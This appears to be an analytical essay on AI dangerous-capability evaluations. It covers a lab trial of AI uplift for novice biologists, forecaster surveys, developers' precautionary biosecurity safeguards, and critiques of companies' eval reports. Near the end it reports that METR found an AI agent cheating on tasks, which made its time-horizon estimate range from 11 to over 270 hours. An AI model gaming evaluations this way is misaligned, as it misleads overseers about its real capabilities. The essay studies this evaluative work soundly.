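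Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). Hong and colleagues counted as failures the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, but even among the 128 who attended regularly, the rates were only 7.8% with the internet alone and 6.3% with AI. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

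### The designers' assumptions

To decide how many people to recruit, the designers used pilot simulations to estimate a success rate for each task. Hong and colleagues published the estimates, so readers can compare them with the results.

| Task | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: result | With AI: assumed | With AI: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
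| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumed rates for all three tasks come from the rates for the separate tasks. The designers assumed that people who managed to grow cells would also tend to manage to produce a virus, with a correlation of 0.40. If two tasks have success rates p and q and a correlation of ρ, the chance of completing both is

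pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

For the internet-only group, this gives 32% for the cell and virus tasks together. Multiplying by 58.5% for the DNA task gives 18.8%.

At the assumed rates, about 14 people with only the internet and 31 with AI would have completed all three tasks. The probability of k or fewer successes among n people, if each has a chance p of succeeding, is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

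where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. If 40.4% had been the true rate with AI, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 1 in 650 billion. If 18.8% had been the true rate with the internet alone, the chance of five or fewer among 76 would have been about 0.2%.

The designers did not record how confident they were in the 40.4% figure, and anyone who doubted it would have been less surprised than this calculation implies. But only very large doubts would have made the result unsurprising. If the true rate had been 20%, about half the assumed rate, the chance of four or fewer successes would still have been only about 1 in 4,400. That chance rises above 5% only if the true rate was below about 11.5%, less than a third of the assumed rate.

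The designers seem to have expected these rates, not just planned for the smallest difference that would matter. Hong and colleagues describe the gap as the one they hypothesized and call the low completion rates unexpected. They say the tasks proved much harder for novices than their pilot tests and the experts they consulted had suggested.

The designers were also wrong about where AI would help. They expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, assuming a gain of 27 percentage points, but the AI group did slightly worse on that task. They assumed the smallest gain, five points, for growing cells, but the AI group did almost 14 points better. The 95% confidence interval for the DNA task runs from about 15 points worse with AI to 9 points better, so the data contradict the assumed gain of 27 points, while the interval for growing cells includes the assumed five points.

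Hong and colleagues also write that novices with only the internet grew cells successfully much more often than expected, and that this challenges the belief that the task depends on skills people learn from a mentor. But they had assumed a success rate of 53% in their own calculation, and the result was 55%, so it did not contradict their written estimate. They may have been thinking of an earlier opinion, or of what biologists generally believe.

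### The designers compared with outside forecasters

Parry and colleagues describe a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 people that makes it possible to compare the designers' expectations with those of outsiders. The table gives the success rates each group expected and the probability of a result as low as the actual one if those rates had been correct.

| | Internet only: expected | Chance of 5 or fewer of 76 | With AI: expected | Chance of 4 or fewer of 77 |
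|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | 18.8% | 0.2% | 40.4% | 1 in 650 billion |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 1 in 1.9 million | 40% | 1 in 420 billion |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 9% | 27% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 43% | 16% | 0.4% |

These probabilities exaggerate everyone's surprise, because nobody was certain of a single figure, but they are still useful for comparing the groups. The superforecasters were nearly right about how novices would do with the internet, but even they expected AI to help much more than it did.

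The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, but only 17 virologists took part, and their difference from the other forecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet-only group). This trial alone does not show that virologists are generally worse than superforecasters at predicting what novices can do.

The designers assumed a larger uplift than any group of forecasters. Their figures imply a benefit of 21.6 percentage points. The gap between the median forecasts was 15 points for the whole sample, 10 for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters. This is the opposite of what the false-objectivity charge implies, which is that designers foresee their own results better than outsiders do.

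The design certainly affected the success rates. More people would probably have succeeded with more time or with written instructions, and a critic could argue that the tasks were so hard that AI had little chance to show a benefit. But the designers chose this level of difficulty believing that between 19% and 40% of people would succeed, and the result did not match that expectation.

### A contradicted difference and a surviving ratio

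The designers had assumed that 40.4% of people with AI would succeed, compared with 18.8% of people without it, a difference of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.15. The trial contradicted the assumed difference but not the assumed ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, well below 21.6. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.15.

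For the separate tasks, the designers' assumptions imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.09 for growing cells, 1.46 for assembling DNA and 1.5 for producing a virus. These ratios also lie inside the trial's intervals. The observed ratio for producing a virus was 1.54, close to the assumed 1.5, although the success rates were less than a third of those assumed.

The trial contradicted the expectation that two in five novices would complete the whole process with AI's help. It did not rule out the belief that AI roughly doubles a novice's chances, largely because it produced too few successes to measure that ratio well.

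### Why so few successes made the trial insensitive

A trial's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. The designers wanted 90% power. For success rates p and q, a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²,

where 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level and 1.282 to 90% power. With the assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the designers calculated.

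The sample was much too small for the actual success rates. With five successes in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result under the test the designers used. That is a success rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the success rate they observed in the internet-only group. If AI doubled the odds of success, the rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase. If AI tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17.4%, with a 73% chance of detection. By the formula above, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have 90% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

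The designers expected 45 people to complete all three tasks, but only nine did. They had based recruitment on that forecast, so the trial could detect a large effect but could easily miss a moderate one. A power calculation made after the trial shows this weakness, but it adds nothing to the confidence interval, which already shows which effects the data can exclude.

Luck could also have decided which group came out ahead. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it in front, at 7.8%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison.

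### Signs of a modest benefit

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, at 69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended regularly, the rates for this task were 80% and 63%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The designers did not correct these results for the number of tasks tested. Marcus's criticism of OpenAI also concerned this kind of correction. One significant result among several comparisons is only moderate evidence, though a designer could reasonably treat each task as a separate question.

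People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole period. Among those who succeeded, people with AI typically needed three attempts instead of four.

Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can raise their group's figures at many steps. A statistical model that accounted for how far each participant got gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped.

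Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a model that allows for differences in participants' skill and assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are somewhat similar. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing all three core tasks by 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35) and the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The designers' original assumption of 2.15 is near the top of the range for the core tasks.

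The model's results suggest a benefit even though fewer people with AI completed all three tasks, because the model also uses the results of people who completed only one or two. If success on each core task were independent of success on the others, the separate success rates would imply that about 1.2% of the internet-only group and 2.0% of the AI group would complete all three. In both groups, more people than that completed all three, presumably because the most capable participants tended to succeed at everything. The internet-only group happened to have five such people and the AI group four.

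This estimate deserves less weight than the measure Hong and colleagues registered beforehand, because they chose the statistical model after seeing the results. Participants also had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so the AI group's better results on the virus task may partly reflect how many of its members got that far, rather than help with the task itself.

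### Why high test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Before the trial began, o3 had outscored 94% of the virologists it was compared with on the Virology Capabilities Test. The designers chose the trial's AI systems partly for their scores on that test and on questions about laboratory protocols and DNA assembly. People who expected a large uplift had good evidence that the systems knew the subject.

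One explanation for the gap is that a question set tests an AI system alone, while the trial tested novices using one. Experts write the questions, using technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide what to tell the AI system and judge whether its answer makes sense.

Some evidence for this comes from Zhang and colleagues' computer-based experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), novices using AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the newest systems scored 55% to 61% without human help. Much of the systems' knowledge apparently never reached the novices' answers. The comparison is rough, because the novices may have used older systems, and only ten people, all from fields such as English and philosophy, took the multiple-choice and written tests.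 The novices still beat the experts' average of 22%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI can help novices outperform experts on such tasks. AI therefore helped novices a great deal when they only had to choose an answer.

Active Site's participants sent AI an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though pictures might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. The heaviest users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This doesn't show that AI was useless to them, since people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped. By contrast, the software developers in METR's study continued to believe that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

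Another possible explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, but it fits the pattern of results poorly. Biologists consider growing cells especially dependent on tacit knowledge, yet of the core tasks, it was the one where novices did best and AI seemed to help most. AI helped least with assembling DNA, which begins with a problem that a participant can solve entirely on a computer. In favor of the explanation, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI system, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text describes badly.

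*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, SecureBio, 2026) argues that people lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. It estimates that someone can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, while learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, as these estimates would suggest. The low success rates on the other tasks don't refute the estimates, because 156 hours may not have been long enough to learn those tasks.

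### Wrong advice from the AI systems

The AI systems also gave participants bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the systems would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of participants' conversations with AI that shows how much the bad advice may have mattered. It concentrates on the first part of the DNA task, in which participants had to work out which pieces would fit together and by what method.

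According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. It seemed that the other 44 had chosen correctly and then failed at the laboratory bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

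On the original count, 21% of the people who chose correctly succeeded at the laboratory work (12 of 56). The revised figure is 41%, so a lack of manual skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper estimate, since nobody can know how the people who chose wrongly would have done with the right materials. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

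Bad advice explains only part of the designers' error. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task, or 32% of the AI group. That is twice the actual rate but far below the 85.5% the designers had assumed. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as limited time, poor technique or the fact that 17 people never requested any materials.

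The new analysis also changes what the trial implies about question sets. Many novices failed at a step where correct advice could have helped. If they had failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better AI advice would have made little difference, and rising test scores would have been a poor guide to what novices could achieve. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 systems were much less reliable when a question was badly worded. A question set written by experts would not reveal that weakness, but designers could build one from the kinds of questions that novices really ask.

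SecureBio campaigns against biological risks and helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has an interest in showing that the trial's result was less reassuring than it appeared. But the recount relies on the participants' notebooks, which other researchers could check.

### The wait for a trial with newer AI systems

Rodriguez and colleagues report that AI systems from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and they think future trials could find a larger uplift. Nobody appears to have published such a trial by then. The earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work that Hong and colleagues cite had at most ten participants or were short, so Active Site's trial remains the main evidence on how AI affects novices' laboratory work.

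In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, explains why such trials are rare. Preparing and running this one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a system and releasing it, and four new leading systems appeared during the trial. Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and he wants researchers to run a trial like this about every six months. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing several AI systems in the same trial would add little to the total.

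A repeat would also show whether the trial's conditions made AI look less useful than it is. Righetti is unsure whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them. Active Site forbade participants to study the tasks at home or ask other people for help, and someone with more time might learn to use AI better. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and produced a virus that is generally considered easier to make than influenza.

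After the forecasters learned the results, Parry and colleagues asked them to predict the outcome of repeating the trial with newer AI systems. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, compared with the 27% they had forecast for the 2025 trial before they knew its results. Most of them had also slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic or left them unchanged. They made these forecasts before the SecureBio and RAND analysis showed how often wrong advice had held participants back.

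## What experts and developers did with the surprising results

The virology and laboratory results had different effects on what experts believed, what developers did and how designers built the next tests. Forecasters changed their minds a good deal about what novices can do in a laboratory, but only slightly about the risk of an epidemic. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their biology safeguards before any test had shown that their systems were dangerous enough to require it.

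### What experts said a high virology score would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute asked survey respondents when AI would match a top team of virologists. It also asked them to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, then to estimate it again assuming AI had reached various capabilities. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

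These conditional forecasts are relevant to the part of the false-objectivity charge that is about how results are interpreted. An expert who says in advance that a certain score would multiply the risk by five cannot easily dismiss that score after a model reaches it.

The two figures also put a limit on how likely the experts can have thought the result was. The estimates were for 2028, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to assume that AI reached the capability in the first quarter of 2026. If M is AI matching the team by then and E is an epidemic in 2028, then

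P(E) ≥ P(M) × P(E | M), so P(M) ≤ 0.3% ÷ 1.5% = 20%.

If an expert gave both median figures, and their 0.3% already allowed for possible progress in AI, then to be consistent they must have put the chance of a match by early 2026 at 20% or less. This is only a rough check, because the medians may come from different people, but it fits with most respondents expecting a match after 2030.

The conditional forecasts are imprecise. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 1.5% if AI scored highly on a written test. The first figure should be higher, because giving that many people the ability to make the virus would be far more dangerous than answering questions well. Respondents may have found it hard to tell such small probabilities apart, or the difference may be noise in a small sample.

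The sample may also not represent biologists in general, since some respondents had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Still, *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* calls the institute's sampling far less biased than that of an earlier survey, whose respondents were chosen because they already worried about existential risks.

### The second survey that never appeared

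By the time the institute published the survey in July 2025, o3 had already matched the virologists. TIME ran the story under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had predicted this increase if AI matched the virologists, which most of them thought was years away. Nobody had yet asked them whether they still believed it, but TIME reported that the institute planned to survey them again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would. No results from a second survey appear to have come out.

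The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports answers from May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert gave AI a 0.08% chance of causing one by 2030 if AI progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. These figures combine every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so they don't show what anyone thought about the VCT.

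Parry and colleagues' survey about the laboratory trial comes closer to showing how experts reacted. It began in August 2025 or later, at least three months after the VCT result became public. Its 77 respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the experts' estimate before the VCT result. If experts in general had reacted as the first group said they would, the median should have been much closer to 1.5%.

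There are innocent explanations. The respondents were mostly or entirely different people, and some may not have known about the VCT result. They may also have been counting on safeguards. In the first survey, experts considered a case in which half of non-experts could make influenza with AI's help. Their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their systems against jailbreaking (tricks that get round refusals) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their protections, but TIME had reported in July that suppliers were not legally required to screen.

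Experts may also depart from their own conditional forecasts. They can easily say that a high score would be alarming when it seems years away. When it arrives, an expert who still sees no epidemics and no novices making viruses may conclude that the test meant less than it had seemed to. That could be a sensible reaction or a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, and only a survey of the original respondents could help to tell which.

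### How forecasters reacted to the laboratory trial

The institute surveyed the forecasters again after the laboratory trial, three months after the first survey, and 65 of the 77 answered. By then they knew that novices with AI had done no better overall in the trial than novices with only the internet. Parry and colleagues also give separate results for the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately.

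| | Lowered their risk estimate | Kept it | Raised it | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 26 | 30 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 15 most accurate | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.10% |

The most accurate forecasters had the least to learn from the result, yet 40% of them lowered their estimates, the same share as in the whole group. Even they may have expected AI to help more than it did, as the superforecasters generally had. But if people had lowered their estimates mainly because the trial surprised them, those it surprised most should have done so more often.

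Part of the change may have come from respondents seeing one another's forecasts, which they were shown along with the trial's results before answering again. In the first survey, a quarter of them had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. Anyone who learned that their estimate was far from most others' had a reason to move it towards the middle, whatever the trial had found. This could explain why some people raised their estimates after the trial produced results that seemed reassuring.

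Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's results and seeing other people's predictions both helped bring the forecasts much closer together. The study had no group that saw the other forecasts but not the trial's results, so it can't separate the two effects. The narrower range is therefore weak evidence that the trial resolved the forecasters' disagreement.

### How large a change the trial justified

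Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer AI systems. The median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each extra percentage point of success raised the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points.

These answers give a rough way to judge the forecasters' reaction. The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.75% on this scale. The actual 5.2% corresponds to about 0.3%. Following the scale would have meant cutting the risk estimate by more than half, but the forecasters' median estimate fell by a third.

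The comparison is not quite fair, because a rise from 5% to 25% in one year would also be a sign of rapid progress in AI. A forecaster could reasonably find such a rise more alarming than a 25% success rate they had expected.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses a more explicit method. It models attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It estimates how many people could make such a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop and how many attacks would turn into epidemics. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk.

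Righetti estimates the risk at 0.15% a year without further help from AI. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make influenza virus, and helps them write attack plans that a panel like RAND's would rate "satisfactory". In that case, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only about sevenfold, to 1.0%, because Righetti assumes that the people who gain the ability are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

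The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI's help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they could see Righetti's own estimates.

Under this model, how far someone should lower their estimate depends on what they believed before the trial. A forecaster who thought there was a 50% chance that AI had reached Righetti's level would estimate the risk at about 0.6% (halfway between 0.15% and 1.0%). If the trial persuaded them that the chance was only 5%, their estimate would fall to about 0.2%. A forecaster who started with a 5% chance would already be close to 0.2% and could hardly go lower.

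The trial is good evidence that AI systems from mid-2025 had not reached that level for novices with eight weeks in a laboratory. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference between the groups was about 7 percentage points, below Righetti's 10, and the participants made a virus easier to produce than influenza.

The forecasters' estimates of the risk in 2028 changed little, and the prospect of better AI by then doesn't justify this well. After seeing the results, they expected only 11% of novices with AI to succeed even in 2030.

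More likely, forecasters had never attributed much of their 0.3% estimate to novices with AI. The survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and governments or trained biologists could also start one deliberately. If these other causes made up 0.2 percentage points of the estimate, a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% removed the entire contribution of novices with AI. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk, as we would expect if this explanation were correct.

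### Stricter safeguards as a precaution

Developers had to decide how to protect their systems before the trial had produced results. Anthropic's safety policy required stricter protections, called ASL-3, for any system that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. The company applied these protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not concluded that the system had this ability. It said it had clearly ruled the ability out for every earlier system but could no longer do so for this one.

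In an Anthropic experiment on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, which was below the company's level of concern of five times as high. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* calls this threshold absurd. The comparison group scored 25%, so five times as much would have been 125%. Anthropic was right not to treat a result below such a threshold as proof of safety.

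OpenAI took a similar approach when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the system as having reached its "high" level of biological risk and applied the matching safeguards, while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies had in effect reversed the burden of proof by acting unless tests showed that a system was safe, rather than waiting for tests to show that it was dangerous. Under this rule, an ambiguous result leads to stricter safeguards instead of no action.

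High test scores had made the second rule hard to satisfy. Righetti explains in his METR post that companies could once argue that their models were safe by pointing to biology tests on which AI did worse than experts. That argument stopped working once AI beat the experts on most of these tests. Developers lost their easiest reason for saying that nobody could make a weapon with AI, although the scores did not prove that anyone could. The tests limited what companies could claim, but the companies still had to judge how to respond.

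### The case for precaution and its costs

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the company's reasoning to TIME in May 2025. He said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". This is much weaker than saying a test had shown it. The case for acting on the claim depends on how bad a mistake would be.

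A simple calculation shows why a weak claim might be enough. Let p be the probability that a system has reached the dangerous level, H the yearly harm if it has, r the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent and C their yearly cost. Safeguards are worth having if

p × r × H > C.

Righetti estimates that his scenario would cause an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. Safeguards that cost $500 million a year and prevented half of this harm (both invented figures) would be worthwhile if the scenario's probability exceeded 1%. No laboratory trial of realistic size could show that the probability was that low.

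The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are. The harm it counts is from AI in general, so one company's safeguards prevent less of it if attackers can switch to another company's system or an open-weight one. The cost includes both engineering and the legitimate scientific questions that filters sometimes refuse when trying to block dangerous requests. Those refusals will matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

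In his METR post, Righetti also argues that a company that waits for a trial to find a danger would have to build its safeguards in a hurry or delay its release, since filters for biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that introduces safeguards early can learn from attempts to break them and from customers' complaints, and so wrongly refuse fewer requests. Righetti therefore separates when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably, and wants companies to think in advance about which results would require them.

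The laboratory trial later included both Opus 4 and GPT-5 and found no significant overall benefit to novices. The companies may therefore have acted earlier than they needed to, at least for novices. But the trial could not rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances, and it did not test people with more experience. A company that adopted safeguards because it could not rule out a risk would need a more precise trial to justify removing them.

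### Forecasts of a company's own ratings

Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise each of four risk ratings during 2025, and Epoch AI later reported the outcomes.

| Type of risk | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
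| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biological threats. Many respondents had written that they did not expect such help, but Epoch AI says that a later system, GPT-5.2, "seems to have met this bar".

The rating only weakly supports this conclusion. OpenAI had said it treated GPT-5 as high-risk without definitive evidence, so a respondent could have correctly judged what AI could do but misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be.

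Epoch AI also cites a study as showing that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. The study is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which is known to show only that respondents underestimated AI's own score on the VCT. When forecasters predicted uplift in a real laboratory, they overestimated it. Because these errors concern different measurements, they don't support a single story about complacent experts.

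A company can prevent an outside forecast about one of its thresholds from being settled by removing the threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the 40% forecast on the persuasion question turned out neither right nor wrong.

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected a restriction soon likewise treated Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. Withholding a model is costly, so the decision is some evidence of what Anthropic believes. But if Anthropic acted out of caution, outsiders who treat its decision as independent proof of danger will be more certain than the company is.

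### The complaint about unexplained conclusions

Outsiders could judge these decisions better if companies explained how they got from scores to conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman complains that they usually don't, and his examples cover much more than OpenAI's biology tests of o3.

Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous biological capabilities because it did not "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages. The only scores the company published were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human baseline. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was worse than an expert or would be safe even if it were better than one.

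OpenAI argued that its systems lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they scored too low on professional capture-the-flag tasks. One of those systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of the tasks, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been high enough. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than its predecessor on three simulated networks. The predecessor had already succeeded on two of the three, so this result did not clearly show that Opus 4 was safe.

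Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together. It applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 but said that the smaller Sonnet 4 remained below the level of concern for biology. It published many scores and thresholds without making clear which ones had determined these conclusions, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman observes that a less capable system can still be dangerous.

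One reader offered a partial defence in the comments, arguing that current tests don't require an AI system to remember things over long periods or keep learning, so high scores may be a poor guide to how useful it is in practice. A company would then be right to demand extremely high scores before it worries. But the reader could not see why Anthropic would then treat one of the two systems as possibly dangerous and the other as safe, since nearly worthless tests cannot justify that distinction.

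When asked what followed from his criticism, Stein-Perlman said he did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. Anthropic tightened its safeguards after testing Opus 4, but this is only weak evidence against his view. Without a stated rule connecting scores to safeguards, outsiders cannot know whether different scores would have changed the decision.

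A company that takes precautions because it "cannot rule out" a danger still has to say what would rule it out. Otherwise it can use the phrase for one system and not for another with similar scores. Stein-Perlman asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and thinks this should be easy.

### How the results changed plans for later tests

The results have had a clearer effect on test design. AISI is making its cyber tests harder now that AI systems have solved its most difficult range. In biology, Active Site's trial gave later designers a measured success rate for novices without AI, a figure experts had disagreed about. In his METR post, Righetti says researchers could now better interpret a future trial that found, for example, an uplift of 15 percentage points.

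Given the measured rate, a trial would need about 88 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 21.6%, using the same standard formula that gave 72 per group under the original assumptions. That is only slightly more than Active Site recruited. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11%, which forecasters expect AI to achieve by 2030, would take about 700 per group. If the forecasters are right, another trial of the same size will probably produce another null result, which would not show that nothing has changed.

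Righetti wants companies to keep running question sets on every new system, with regular trials to check whether the scores reflect what people can do. Some systems would then go months without a recent trial. He accepts this if their developers can add safeguards after release and the danger in the meantime is tolerable. This approach would not work for open-weight systems, because their developers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

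The trial cost $1.9 million, but question sets can also be expensive. Righetti estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million. Researchers can reuse a question set on each new system, but a set meant mainly to show that AI does worse than experts loses much of its value once AI overtakes them, often within months.

Active Site plans to repeat its trial. It also sees room to study other skills, specialised biological software, and people with more training, such as doctoral students. Righetti considers trials with experts essential but much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and, if they are working on something new, the designers have no established procedure to measure success against. He suggests starting with small pilot studies now. He also recommends collecting predictions in advance, which he found very useful for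 interpreting the first trial.

### A time horizon with three values

Even in new tests, designers' choices can affect the result more than any difference between AI systems does. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the system had cheated. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

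An invented example shows how cheating can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in 8, cheating in 8 and failing in 4. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they exclude those attempts and 80% if they count cheating as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time, so these tasks are beyond its horizon under the first rule and well within it under the other two. Testers estimate the horizon in hours by fitting a curve to the success rates. Because the curve measures task length in doublings, a moderate change in the success rate can multiply the horizon several times.

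METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest, or about four and a half doublings. METR's earlier results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the gap represents about 19 months of AI progress. A forecast of a 70-hour horizon could therefore have been almost exactly right, far too high or far too low, depending on which figure is used.

Counting an attempt in which the agent cheated as a success overstates its skill, because it has not shown that it can do the task. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate its skill, since it might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Leaving the attempt out avoids both problems, but biases the result if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard.

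METR published all three figures, which let readers see how much the result depended on how it counted the cheating. If it had published only one, the charge of false objectivity would have fitted well, because readers would have mistaken a scoring decision for a measurement of the system. Anyone who needs a single number to compare with a threshold still has to decide how to count the cheating, and should do so before seeing the result under each rule.

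## The argument from surprise, premise by premise

People who only put numbers on their own opinions should not be surprised by the numbers, yet the designers of several dangerous capability tests were. This suggests an argument against the false-objectivity charge:

1. If a test only restated its designers' views, its results would not contradict them.
2. Results have contradicted recorded expectations.
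3. Faults in the tests did not produce these contradictions.
4. Experts could not explain the results away at will.
5. Therefore, the tests constrain what experts can reasonably believe.

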